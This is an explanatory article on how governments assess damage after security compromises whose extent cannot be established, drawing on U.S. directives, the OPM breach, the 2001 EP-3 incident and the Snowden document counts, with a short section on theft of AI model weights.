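# Damage assessments after security compromises whose extent cannot be determined

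## What a damage assessment is and why the extent of a loss can stay unknown

A damage assessment is a formal study of a compromise, meaning a loss of control over secret information. It covers which information reached, or may have reached, someone not authorised to have it, how that happened, and what harm has followed or may follow. Governments order these studies after the arrest of a spy, a leak to the press, the disappearance of a codebook or an intrusion into a computer network. They use them to decide which agents to withdraw, which codes to replace and which plans to abandon.

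Often nobody can list what the adversary got, sometimes for decades, although most official procedure assumes that somebody can. Officials still have to make their decisions without that list.

Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, sets the rules for American intelligence agencies. It dates from 2014 and applies to classified national intelligence. Every assessment must include ten items, lettered (a) to (j). They can be grouped under four questions, though the directive does not group them this way.

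| Question | Required contents |
|---|---|
| What did the owner lose? | The compromised intelligence, including sources, methods and activities (a) |
| How did it happen? | The circumstances (b); any foreign involvement, with trends in foreign tradecraft and signs of targeting (e); weaknesses in security, counterintelligence, information assurance or personnel management that may have helped (f) |
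| With what effect? | The impact, judged by classification level, amount of information, length of exposure, breadth of the organisations with a stake, and life cycle of the affected systems (c); an estimate of actual or potential damage (d); the likelihood and consequences of the information spreading further (g) |
| What should the owner do? | Areas where more damage may occur without corrective action (h); recommendations to prevent a repeat, where appropriate (i); a summary of findings for use in later cases (j) |

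Nearly every other item depends on item (a), the identification of the compromised material. An assessor who cannot identify the material cannot state its amount for item (c) and must estimate the damage for item (d) without knowing what was lost. The directive has no instruction for that situation. Only item (g) calls for a likelihood, and it is the likelihood that material that has already got out will spread further, not that it got out at all.

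When the compromised material comes from a single agency and affects only that agency, its head conducts the assessment, after the National Counterintelligence Executive has helped confirm that no one else is affected. A joint team handles wider cases. An agency can therefore end up judging its own loss, which readers of the assessment should keep in mind. In comments on its *Draft Guidelines for the Preparation of Damage Assessments* (1983), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, argued that the job should go to the agency that first classified the information, not the one that wrote the compromised document. The NSA pointed out that a military headquarters might write a message using facts that came from a national agency.

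Directive 732 distinguishes a damage assessment from an equity review, which is a narrower inventory of what may have been lost, who originated it, which departments have a stake (an "equity") in it, and which programmes, operations or assets it may affect. An equity review contains no analysis or recommendations. When the extent of a loss is unclear, it is easier to finish than a damage assessment because it covers what may have been lost. But people may then quote the inventory as if it were a finding about what was actually lost.

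### Suspected and actual compromise

Directive 732 requires agencies to assess any "actual or suspected" compromise that may damage national security, so they must do an assessment even when the theft is unproven. The directive sets no deadline for starting one.

Congress added deadlines in December 2023, in section 3235a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, must notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days of learning of an "actual or potential" significant compromise. The notice must summarise the circumstances and the intelligence "revealed or potentially revealed", and include a first appraisal of the damage. A damage assessment must also begin within seven days, but only if the compromise is actual.

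This difference matters in uncertain cases. Once an assessment starts under the U.S. Code, the Director must brief the committees within 30 days and every 90 days after that until it is complete, then give them the final version. None of these duties applies while a compromise remains only potential. Agencies must still assess it under Directive 732, but the statute guarantees Congress only the opening notice. Even for an actual compromise, the Director has to supply copies of the disclosed documents with the briefings, which is not straightforward when the agency doesn't know which documents the adversary has.

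### Access, copying, possession and use

Much of the confusion in public arguments about espionage comes from treating four separate facts as one. Access means the intruder could reach the data. Copying means the intruder duplicated it. Possession means an adversary now holds the copy, and use means the adversary has exploited it.

Access requires more than presence. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995), an instruction on communications security (COMSEC, the protection of codes and cipher equipment), defines access as having both the opportunity and the ability to learn, use, copy, remove or tamper with the material. Someone standing in the room does not have access if locks or an escort keep them from seeing the material. Similarly, an intruder in a company's email system does not necessarily have access to its design files.

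Investigators can establish one fact about a compromise and still be unable to establish the next, as an invented case shows. A shipyard keeps the design of a quiet propeller on one server. In March its security team discovers that somebody logged in to that server in January with an engineer's stolen password, which gave access to the design folder. The team knows the intruder could open the folder, but it can't tell whether the intruder copied anything because the server kept no record of which files anyone opened.

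Suppose the team then finds stored network traffic from January showing that an archive was sent to a rented computer abroad, and can match the archive to the design. The team now knows that the design was copied, but can only guess whether a foreign navy has it. The rented computer may have failed before anyone collected the archive, or the intruder may have been a criminal who never found a buyer. Two years later, a defector brings out photographs of the drawings in a naval institute's safe. The team then knows that the navy has the design, but not whether the navy has used it. Even a quieter foreign submarine would not prove that it had, because the navy's engineers might have solved the problem on their own.

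The evidence need not arrive in that order. If the foreign propeller reproduced a drafting mistake peculiar to the shipyard's drawings, that would be strong evidence of copying, possession and use, even if the shipyard had no logs. When reading someone else's assessment, it is useful to ask which of the four facts the evidence supports, because words like "stole" and "obtained" can refer to any of them.

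### Grades of finding

Official terms classify incidents by how sure the investigators are, but they don't match the four facts exactly. For classified intelligence in general, Directive 732 distinguishes loss, compromise and suspected compromise without defining any of them. It requires an assessment after an actual or suspected compromise, but only permits one after an actual or suspected loss that could harm national security.

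The rules for cryptographic material are more exact. The evaluation guide attached to the U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000) requires the evaluating authority to choose one of three grades. "Compromise" applies if the material is "irretrievably lost", or if the available information "clearly proves" that it was made available to an unauthorised person. "Compromise cannot be ruled out" applies if the material could have been made available to such a person but there is no clear proof that it was. "No compromise" requires clear proof that it was not.

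A finding of "no compromise" requires proof, just as a finding of compromise does. An investigator with no records cannot reach it, however unlikely theft may seem, and the case tends to stay in the middle grade, "compromise cannot be ruled out". A cipher clerk's unexplained absence, for example, gets this grade unless there is evidence of theft, missing keys or defection.

The guide, though, assigns its most serious grade, compromise, to some cases in which the facts are unknown. These include cipher keys that are missing, keys that staff believe they destroyed but cannot document destroying, and keys that turn up again after a period when nobody can vouch for their secure handling. Unauthorised access to keys also counts as a compromise, even without evidence of copying. This rule reflects caution more than a factual finding about an adversary, and it is probably tolerable because a cipher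 key can often be replaced, unlike an agent's name or the physics of a warhead.

Pentagon contracts also use the word "compromise" broadly. Their standard terms are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), whose *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) includes in its definition a breach of a system's security policy in which unauthorised copying "may have occurred". If such a contract covered the propeller design, the shipyard would have had a compromise to report in March, when it was still unknown whether the design had been copied. Section 3235a, by contrast, does not define an "actual" compromise. An agency that counts unauthorised access as an actual compromise must give Congress a full assessment, while an agency that waits for proof of copying may have to give only a notice.

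The U.S. Air Force guide separates the finding from the response, an idea that is useful well beyond ciphers. A controlling authority can replace keys based on a first report and later conclude that there was no compromise. It can also grade an incident as a compromise but leave the keys in service if replacing them is unwarranted or not feasible. The deadlines fit this approach, because for keys in current use, and for any suspected espionage, the evaluator has to grade the initial report or respond to it within 24 hours, long before an investigation could finish.

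### Why the uncertainty lasts

The extent of a loss most often stays unknown because records are missing. Computers overwrite their logs, many never record when a file is read, and intruders sometimes delete the logs that exist. Under the DFARS clause, a contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, then preserve images of the affected systems and any relevant captures of network traffic for at least 90 days. This protects evidence that exists at the time of discovery, but it cannot recover traffic from a year earlier that nobody stored. The same problem hampered the inquiry into the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

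The surviving evidence also affects what assessors can measure. The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015) describes the procedure for unclassified technical data. The contractor submits copies of the compromised files or, if that is impractical, a bit-for-bit image of the whole drive. Engineers, scientists, intelligence staff and military operators who know the subject then judge what the compromise means. This is a good way to find out how much the material matters, but the experts are working from the contractor's copy. Unless other evidence shows what the intruder took, they can establish only the most that could have been taken.

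The extent of a data theft can be hard to determine because copying a file can leave the original unchanged. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined exfiltration as the unauthorised release of data from inside a system, including copying through covert network channels and copying to unauthorised media. Theft by insiders is even harder to assess because they have legitimate reasons to open files. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave classified documents to journalists in 2013, officials had to distinguish what he took from what he could access.

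Sometimes there is too much material to reconstruct a loss in full. When an adversary may hold the key to an encrypted voice system, the U.S. Air Force instruction of 1995 treats a formal review of the traffic as impractical except in unusual circumstances. Users are to regard every conversation during the life of that key as possibly compromised. Officials know they will never learn what an eavesdropper heard, so they work on the assumption that all the conversations were overheard.

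An adversary also has reason to hide what it has obtained. An intelligence service that has broken a cipher or copied a war plan gains most while the owner keeps relying on it, so it will disguise the source of what it learns and may pass up chances to act. During the Second World War, German naval investigators looked into suspicious U-boat losses and concluded that their Enigma cipher was sound, while Britain was reading much of the traffic and taking care to hide the fact. The absence of visible use is therefore weak evidence that an adversary lacks a secret, at least when it could benefit from the secret covertly. It is stronger evidence when using the secret would require building something that outsiders could see.

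Even when a rival visibly uses the compromised knowledge, the rival may have learned it through its own research, open publications, a purchased example of the product, or a different leak. The theft may also have combined with these routes. For example, a stolen document might only have confirmed that a line of work was worth pursuing, which would have saved the rival some time without supplying the capability. The victim's logs cannot show how much time the rival saved.

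### Model weights

All of these difficulties also arise with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which is very expensive, but the finished weights are just files. Anyone who has them can run the model, given suitable software and enough computing hardware, without repeating the training or having further contact with the developer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending that much data out evenly over 90 days would require about two megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream.

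Copying the weights can also look like normal work. A developer moves weights between machines to test the model and serve customers, so one more transfer may not stand out, and the original still works afterwards. A thief can run the copy on private hardware, where the developer can't see it. A rival model with similar abilities might come from independent research or from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), neither of which requires a copy of the weights. The size of the files helps the defender. Two terabytes is far larger than most stolen documents, and a company that limits and records its outgoing traffic can at least calculate whether a complete copy could have left in the time available.

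## Reconstructing a loss when the records are missing

An investigator with no record of what an intruder copied can still set lower and upper bounds on the loss. The lower bound is the material that evidence shows the intruder took. The upper bound is the most the intruder could have taken, given their access, time and capacity to transfer the data. An assessment needs both, because with only the lower bound, an agency without logs could report a small loss just because it couldn't confirm a larger one.

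The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the period of access. Find the earliest and latest signs of the intruder and note what each date rests on, since either may move as the inquiry goes on.
2. List everything the intruder could reach in that period, including systems that trusted the one the intruder entered. This takes an inventory of what the owner held and where.
3. Mark which systems kept logs on which days. A calendar with a row for each system works well, because its blank squares show where a theft would have left no record.
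4. Look for traces of copying, first in the logs and then elsewhere: old malware, leftover archives, records kept by other organisations, witnesses, returned equipment.
5. State the confirmed minimum and the upper bound, with the evidence for each. A blank square on the calendar raises the upper bound but adds nothing to the confirmed minimum. With digital files, a calculation of how much data the connection could carry may bring the upper bound down again.

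### The OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps personnel records for the federal civil service. At the time of the breach, it also held background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances, with details such as drug use, gambling debts and mental health consultations. The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican majority staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The staff did not name a culprit, but Krebs on Security (2016) noted that many observers blamed hackers working with the Chinese government.

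OPM learned from the computer emergency team at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on 20 March 2014 that data was leaving its network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder before acting. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the intruder took documents about the background-check systems while they watched. A witness told the committee that the documents would make an attacker more familiar with how those systems fitted together and might contain account or machine names.

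On 7 May 2014 a second intruder logged in with credentials issued to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a back door. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May without knowing about the second, who copied the background investigations of 21.5 million people in July and August. In December the second intruder took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees from an Interior Department data centre that stored them for OPM. On or about 26 March 2015 the intruder took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. OPM noticed suspicious traffic on 15 April, more than 11 months after the second intruder had arrived.

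The evidence for these thefts varies in quality. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), which drew on an official timeline, reports that analysts found signs of the December theft four months later in stored network-flow records. These records show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. The House Oversight Committee wrote only that the fingerprint data "appears to have been exfiltrated" around the date given. All of these thefts belong in the confirmed minimum, but an assessor should record that the fingerprint date is less certain.

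### What the OPM records could not show

Investigators later found malware showing that somebody had access to OPM's network in July 2012. But OPM did not begin logging traffic in and out of its background-check system until March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, a news account of the majority report.

| Period | What investigators know about the intruders | Traffic logs for the background-check system |
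|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to October 2013 | Malware shows that they had access | None |
| November 2013 to early March 2014 | Traces of activity connected with the stolen documents and, from December, with the later thefts | None |
| March 2014 to April 2015 | They took the documents, background investigations, personnel records and fingerprints | Yes, but staff missed the second intruder |

A committee staffer told Nextgov that the United States will probably never know what data the intruders touched during a period of about 17 months. The committee's dates also give 17 months between July 2012 and December 2013, when investigators have their first evidence of activity connected with the theft of background investigations and personnel records. For the background-check system, 20 months is the better figure, because OPM didn't start logging that system's traffic until 20 months after July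 2012. The evidence from December 2013 establishes only that an intruder was active, not everything the intruder did that winter.

Even 20 months could be too short, because July 2012 is only the date of the earliest malware found. When Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015) appeared, the earliest activity officials had disclosed was from November 2013, so the later discovery moved the start back 16 months. The end date moved too. Andy Ozment, a senior DHS cybersecurity official, testified that new login controls had blocked further unauthorised access from January 2015, according to IAPP's *Federal CIO Backs OPM Director*, but the committee later dated the fingerprint theft to March.

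OPM also could not make a complete list of what the intruders might have reached. According to the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, told a June 2015 hearing about a November 2014 finding by OPM's inspector general that the agency had no comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. This is arguably a worse problem than the missing logs, because an agency can at least assume that everything it holds was taken if it knows what it holds, and OPM did not know exactly.

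The House Oversight Committee judged that the intruder probably first reached OPM's mainframe in June 2014. If so, data held only on the mainframe was safe throughout the unlogged months, which narrows the range of possible losses. But that judgement rests on the same incomplete evidence as everything else, so an assessor should describe an early theft from the mainframe as unlikely but possible.

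The majority staff concluded that, because of security gaps and inadequate logging, nobody will ever be able to list with full confidence everything the attackers took. They may also have taken material beyond the background investigations, personnel records and fingerprints known to be stolen, and nobody can now produce the evidence to settle the matter. OPM also wiped later evidence from a forensic device before returning it in August 2015 to CyTech, a security company that had demonstrated its software at the agency. The House Oversight Committee eventually saw a sample of the images the device had collected, because the DHS emergency team had kept copies.

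### How the counts changed

In July 2014, after press reports of an intrusion, OPM acknowledged losing some material but said that this included no personal information. The majority staff later reported that the intruders had also obtained some contractors' names and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers.

The large figures came a year later. On 4 June 2015 OPM announced the loss of 4.2 million people's personnel records. By late June officials were discussing a figure of about 18 million people for the background investigations. OPM explained that this was the number of Social Security numbers in the database, according to Nextgov's *Hacked OPM and Background Check Contractors Lacked Logs, DHS Says* (2015). Counting what the database held would be a way to set an upper bound for that system, but the count was too low, and on 9 July OPM raised it to 21.5 million. The fingerprint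 count also grew, from an early estimate of 1.1 million to 5.6 million that September.

The jump from 4.2 million to 21.5 million came mostly from the discovery of another theft, while the later increases came from further analysis of the files. A revised figure means that the intruder did more than investigators had thought only if it reflects a newly discovered theft. The totals also overlap. FCW gave a combined total of 22 million people for the background investigations and personnel records, which implies that more than 3 million were in both. The fingerprints belonged to people already counted in the 21.5 million.

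### The Democratic members' objections

The committee's Democrats did not endorse the majority report, and their senior member, Elijah Cummings, released a separate staff memo the same day. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), he objected that the Republicans had neglected contractors' role, although the attackers had used a contractor's credentials to get in. He also thought they had treated OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, unfairly. By his account, OPM found the intruders with tools she had deployed, after the intelligence agencies and everyone else had missed them.

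Part of this dispute was over who discovered the breach. CyTech had demonstrated its software at OPM on 21 April 2015, and press reports credited the company with the discovery. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First* (2016) states that OPM found the breach five or six days earlier, which is consistent with the 15 April date in the majority's own timeline.

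These objections matter for deciding who was to blame, but they don't make the loss easier to measure. If anything, the Democrats' emphasis on contractors adds to the uncertainty. KeyPoint and USIS, another investigations contractor, had also been breached, and DHS could not determine how the attackers entered either company because both lacked logs. USIS told Cummings that the intruders might have compromised information on 31,387 people, and Nextgov reported that about 27,000 employee records were potentially exposed at KeyPoint.

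### What officials did about the people in the files

Officials notified people without waiting for proof that an adversary had read their files. In December 2014, after discovering another breach at KeyPoint, OPM began writing to more than 48,000 federal employees whose information the intruders might have obtained, according to Tripwire's *The OPM Breach*. For the main theft, the Department of Defense notified the 21.5 million people in the background files and finished its first round of letters in December 2015, seven months after OPM declared a major incident. The government offered them three years of identity theft protection, which Congress extended to ten, with $5 million of liability insurance.

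Identity protection deals with fraud, which was probably the lesser danger if the thief was a foreign intelligence service. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran its own background checks, so OPM had no files on CIA officers who were posing as diplomats. Anyone who compared the stolen files with a list of embassy staff could look for staff who had no file. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the American embassy in Beijing, as Krebs on Security recounted from a *Washington Post* report.

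A count of stolen records would have missed those officers, because OPM never held their records. The danger also depended on how complete the stolen copy was. If the Chinese government had obtained only half the files, it could have inferred little from a missing name, since many genuine diplomats would have been missing too. The CIA acted as though the copy was nearly complete when it withdrew its officers.

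The intruders might also have changed records, for example by deleting something damaging from the file of an applicant they had recruited. According to IAPP, Ozment testified that they had the kind of access needed to do this. He had no proof that they had, and said his colleagues would think it unlikely. An inventory of what may have been copied would not show such changes, so the assessor has to check the surviving records against older backups or paper originals.

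### The EP-3 aircraft

Physical losses can be easier to reconstruct. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that intercepted radio and radar signals. The damaged plane landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces.

A joint U.S. Navy and NSA team completed a secret assessment that July. The Intercept made its details public in *Burn After Reading*, publishing a copy from the documents Edward Snowden had taken. OPM's investigators could date the first intrusion only by the earliest malware they found, but the EP-3 assessors knew roughly when China gained control of the aircraft. They also had witnesses to what happened on board and could inspect the equipment afterwards.

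The assessment team still lacked a reliable list of what the plane had carried. The inventories did not record the contents of computers or paper files in enough detail, and crew members had brought personal notes and unnecessary documents. The team therefore relied on the crew's memory. It reviewed their first debriefings in Hawaii and interviewed all 24 again in Maryland, promising to use their answers only for the assessment so that nobody had a reason to hide a mistake. The timing was poor because the Navy and NSA did not set up the team until 26 days after the collision, and the crew had gone on 30 days' leave soon after their release.

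The crew had tried to destroy what they could, with little training and no proper tools. They threw codebooks, key material and two laptops out of a hatch, tore papers by hand, and stamped on computers or bent them over a chair. Technicians repeated this treatment to find out whether it worked. One of the damaged computers was a portable machine for processing signals from foreign weapons and radar systems. When technicians treated a similar machine as the crew had, its hard drive survived undamaged, but the drive in the machine that China returned was shattered inside. The assessors concluded that Chinese personnel had broken it after reading the data. They reached the same conclusion about a laptop with signals-analysis software, whose case was intact but whose drives were in pieces.

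These tests are good evidence about who broke the drives. The copying is a reasonable inference, since China had little reason to destroy drives it had not read. Other evidence was more direct. Two specialised circuit boards were missing from the signals-processing computer, and somebody had removed a tape of intercepted Chinese naval communications from its recorder. These items belong in the confirmed minimum, at least for possession.

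The inspectors lifted floorboards and looked into closed spaces with optical probes. They removed and examined more than 500 pieces of equipment and checked about 300 for tampering. Some signs of Chinese inspection were obvious, such as a component mounted upside down. In other cases, they could tell only with a microscope that somebody had tried to reverse engineer a circuit board or chip.

The assessors presumed that China had obtained all the data on the two sensitive computers, most of the classified documents about radar signals, instructions for monitoring particular Chinese military transmissions, and some cipher keys. They left out most of the code material because the crew had thrown an estimated 95 per cent of it into the sea, where recovery was very unlikely. They could set a tight upper bound on the damage from the remaining keys. American experts had shown that they could reassemble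 key tape torn in the way the crew described, so the team assumed that Chinese experts could too. The keys were useful only for reading traffic sent on 31 March and 1 April, a weekend. NSA asked the Pacific network authorities what they had sent on those days and learned that it was mostly minor tactical reports of brief value.

The team rated damage as low if normal effort would be enough to recover from it, medium if it was significant and would take a concerted effort to repair, and high if it was grave and beyond repair. It rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence against China as medium. It rated the damage to the overall American signals intelligence effort against China as low, because the aircraft carried nothing about the most sensitive national sources. It also rated the damage to American ciphers as low. Officials had replaced all the communications keys within 15 hours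 of the landing, and they replaced a worldwide key for the Global Positioning System by 12 April.

The assessors called these ratings worst-case because they assumed that China would fully exploit whatever it had obtained. They were less able to assume the worst about what the plane had carried, because they relied partly on the crew's recollections. They acknowledged this and said they were less confident about personal notes and electronic media than about the main equipment. Readers of a "worst case" assessment should check whether the term covers both what may have been lost and how it could be used.

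### What a clean search is worth

The inspectors found no Chinese listening devices in the returned aircraft, but they admitted that one might have been undetectable. KeyPoint's chief executive told Congress in 2015 that the company had seen no evidence connecting its own intrusion with OPM's. A committee aide told Nextgov that forensic experts had found no such evidence because KeyPoint had never set up logs, and compared this to a shop switching off its security camera. How reassuring such a finding is depends on how likely the search was to detect a theft if one had occurred.

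If theft has even odds, we would expect 50 thefts in 100 cases. A search that detects 40 per cent of thefts and never gives a false alarm would detect 20 of them. It would find nothing in the other 80 cases, 30 of which would be thefts. The probability of theft after a search that finds nothing is therefore 30 in 80, or 37.5 per cent, only 12.5 percentage points lower than before.

If *p* is the probability of theft before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would detect a theft, the probability of theft after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The same calculation can be done with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if theft occurred divided by its probability if theft did not occur. Here a clean result has a probability of 0.6 if there was a theft and 1 if there was none, so the ratio is 0.6, and odds of 1 to 1 become 0.6 to 1. Starting from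 even odds, a clean result from a better search lowers the probability of theft much further.

| Share of thefts the search would catch | Probability of theft after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent (no logs) | 50 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 4.8 per cent |

Investigators can roughly estimate the detection rate from the share of the intrusion period that logs cover. OPM's intruders had access for about 33 months, from July 2012 to April 2015, and the background-check system had traffic logs for the last 13. Suppose there was one further theft from that system. If it was equally likely to happen in any month, and analysts would recognise it wherever logs existed, a search of the logs would have a 39 per cent chance of finding it. Neither assumption is quite right. The intruder probably could not reach the mainframe in the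 early months, which makes an undetected early theft less likely, but staff also failed to spot the theft of the background investigations while it was happening. Still, an estimate like this is more useful than saying only that investigators found no evidence.

A second search helps only if it can catch thefts that the first one missed. A search of network records held by a different organisation might do this, for instance. If it had an independent 40 per cent chance of detection, it would lower the probability from 37.5 to 26.5 per cent. A second team reading the same incomplete logs would change the figure very little, because both teams would miss any theft that left no entry.

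## Sorting what an insider took by strength of evidence

After Edward Snowden left the NSA's site in Hawaii in May 2013, investigators could list many of the files he had accessed, but they could not tell whether he had taken copies of most of these files out of the building. Yet by early 2014 senators and generals were referring to 1.7 million stolen documents, a figure based on files he had "touched".

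### How "touched" became "stolen"

The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) quotes an interview that General Keith Alexander gave soon after retiring as NSA director. He doubted that anybody knew what Snowden "actually took with him". He said the NSA could accurately count only what Snowden had touched and "may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents.

Snowden did not necessarily open or take every file he touched. emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), a post on a national security blog, quotes the journalist Charlie Savage, who described the touched files as essentially those that Snowden's search program had indexed. A program can index a file that nobody opens. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), Snowden first saved material to his own drive inside the NSA's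 network. Taking it out of the building was a separate step, so even a download was not proof of theft.

Public accounts soon dropped these distinctions. In December 2013 a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News referred to 1.7 million documents that Snowden was "believed to have accessed". That month an interviewer gave Richard Ledgett, who ran the NSA's damage assessment, the same figure for how much Snowden took. "I wouldn't dispute that," Ledgett replied, according to the script in CBS News' *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* (2013). A separate CBS News article then said Ledgett had described "the 1.7 million stolen documents".

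On 8 January 2014 the Pentagon told Congress in talking points that Snowden had "downloaded" nearly 1.7 million files, which it called a "potential compromise". VICE News' *Inside Washington's Quest to Bring Down Edward Snowden* later published the talking points. Three weeks after they were sent, Senator Susan Collins cited the same number at a public hearing but described the documents as stolen. She said they would stand more than three miles high if printed and stacked. The transcript is in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Unauthorized Disclosures Have "Caused Grave Damage to Our National Security"* (2014). The comparison added no evidence of theft, and the House Intelligence Committee later gave the same height for 1.5 million documents.

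The Daily Beast's *Snowden Keeps Outwitting U.S. Spies* (2014) quotes February testimony to the House Intelligence Committee by General Michael Flynn, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm. "Everything that he touched, we assume that he took," Flynn said of Edward Snowden. The DIA's assessment also assumed that the documents had reached America's adversaries or would do so. The agency made both assumptions although its evidence mainly showed only that Snowden had accessed the documents.

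An official defended the first assumption to The Daily Beast by arguing that Snowden had little time before someone would detect him, so he had presumably bundled up the files and left. This is weak support for the idea that he copied everything on every system he visited, because haste makes indiscriminate copying more likely but also limits how much a person can copy.

### What each figure counted

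By June 2014 officials had lowered their estimate of how many documents Snowden took, from 1.77 million to 1.5 million, according to the Lawrence Journal-World column *Snowden's impact being reassessed*. The column reported that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said Snowden apparently had taken less than officials first thought, because he "couldn't pull down" a lot of what he had looked at.

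| Figure | What it counted | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million, December 2013 to March 2014 | Files that Snowden had touched or downloaded | How many he had only touched |
| 1.77 million, the estimate that officials had dropped by June 2014 | Documents they had assumed he took | Whether this was the 1.7 million before rounding |
| 1.5 million, June 2014 | Documents he had probably downloaded, whereabouts unknown | Whether it included another 200,000 that officials thought journalists had |
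| 1.5 million, House Intelligence Committee, 2016 | Documents he "removed", not counting blank ones | How many he had carried out of the building |
| 374,000, House Intelligence Committee, 2016 | Blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system | Whether earlier totals included them |

The figures don't fully add up. Subtracting the blank documents from 1.77 million leaves about 1.4 million, not 1.5 million. If the June 2014 figure of 1.5 million excluded the 200,000 documents that journalists supposedly had, the total was still about 1.7 million, barely lower than before. The House Intelligence Committee wrote "more than 1.5 million" in some places and "nearly 1.5 million" in another.

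The 374,000 blank documents appear only in a footnote to the committee's review. Including them would raise the total to almost 1.9 million, and they would make up a fifth of it. It makes sense to leave them out of an estimate of harm because they reveal no secrets, but they are evidence of how Snowden collected files. As emptywheel pointed out, nobody would choose to leak so many blank documents, so he must have gathered at least some material without looking at it. The committee also found that his tools downloaded everything within reach.

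Indiscriminate collection weakens an argument that several lawmakers made about Snowden's motives. They pointed out that most of the documents concerned military matters and had nothing to do with surveillance of citizens. A DIA report that VICE News obtained put the number of Defense Department files at more than 900,000. But if the tools copied whatever they could reach, the mix of subjects mainly reflects what the networks held. That mix is relevant to the possible damage but poor evidence of what he was looking for.

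### What the audit records could not settle

Mazzetti and Schmidt (2013) reported in *Officials Say U.S. May Never Know Extent of Snowden's Leaks* that the Hawaii site lacked the up-to-date software that other NSA sites used to monitor where employees went on the network. According to iTnews' *NSA's anti-leak upgrade hobbled by bandwidth issue*, the main reason was that the site's connection was too slow to run the software well.

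Better monitoring might not have answered every question about what was taken. Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data between servers, so his copying looked like normal work and set off no alarms. A log may also identify an account without showing who was using it. With such records, investigators still have to determine whether the suspect was the person who accessed each file, whether they copied it, and whether the copy left the network.

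In December 2013 the NSA was still so unsure of what was missing that officials sometimes first learned about a document when a reporter asked about it. This raises doubt about using the touched files as an upper bound, which is valid only if the records captured every file Snowden reached. If the records missed some, he could have taken documents that were never on the list, even though most of the listed files may never have left the building.

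An assessor can test such a list against documents known to have leaked. Suppose newspapers publish 100 documents and only 92 of them are on the owner's list of touched files. The list omits eight documents that certainly got out, and probably others, so it is not an upper bound on what the insider took. It may be more or less than 92 per cent complete, because editors choose what to publish and the 100 are therefore not a random sample.

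In June 2014, investigators lowered their estimate after reconstructing the top-secret files as they had stood when Snowden had access. A reconstruction like this can show that some files were not available to him or that a download would have failed, but not what he did with the downloads that succeeded.

### The Pentagon's review of everything

A Pentagon task force, which Flynn set up in July 2013, carried out one of the government's two main reviews of the documents Snowden took. Its core members had worked on the review of the military and diplomatic files leaked to WikiLeaks in 2010. More than 20 agencies had gone through over 740,000 pages line by line for that review, according to BuzzFeed News. Between 200 and 250 people worked on the Pentagon's Snowden review on any given day.

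The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents. The House Intelligence Committee described the purpose as finding "the maximum extent of the possible damage". A full review is a good way to find this upper bound on harm, provided that the list of documents is complete. The department can learn which war plans or weapons would be in danger if an adversary had the files, and can start changing those plans and weapons. It has to decide separately whether to act as though an adversary does have the files.

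The review could not show that the damage had happened. By June 2016 the department had listed 13 items, eight of them about military capabilities. The committee warned that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had this information. An assessor should keep that "if" in every summary.

The DIA's first full assessment, dated 18 December 2013, was easier to misread. It called the scope of the "compromised knowledge" staggering. emptywheel's *Why Can't Jason Leopold Have the Information Mike Rogers Already Leaked* argues that "compromised" here meant only that Snowden's software had accessed the information, and that the document described damage that might follow if the information got out. This reading is plausible, given Flynn's testimony, but outsiders can't confirm it. When VICE News sued for the task force's internal reports, the DIA released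 more than 100 pages, drafted between September 2013 and April 2014, but blacked out almost everything except some subheadings.

### Three tiers

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, took a narrower approach. It sorted the documents into three tiers:

- **Tier One** contained documents that the media had disclosed in whole or in part.
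- **Tier Two** contained unpublished documents that, on the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected while collecting Tier One. Officials believed that he or his associates had given these to journalists.
- **Tier Three** contained the rest. Officials assumed that Snowden had taken these documents but did not know where they were.

In June 2014 an official put about 300 documents in Tier One, the group with the strongest evidence, 200,000 in Tier Two and 1.5 million in Tier Three. By August 2016 the published documents still made up less than 0.1 per cent of nearly 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500.

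Tier Two depends on an inference. If Snowden's tools copied a whole folder and a newspaper later published one document from it, he probably took the others too. But the published document proves only that he took something from the folder, and he might have sorted through the folder before handing anything over.

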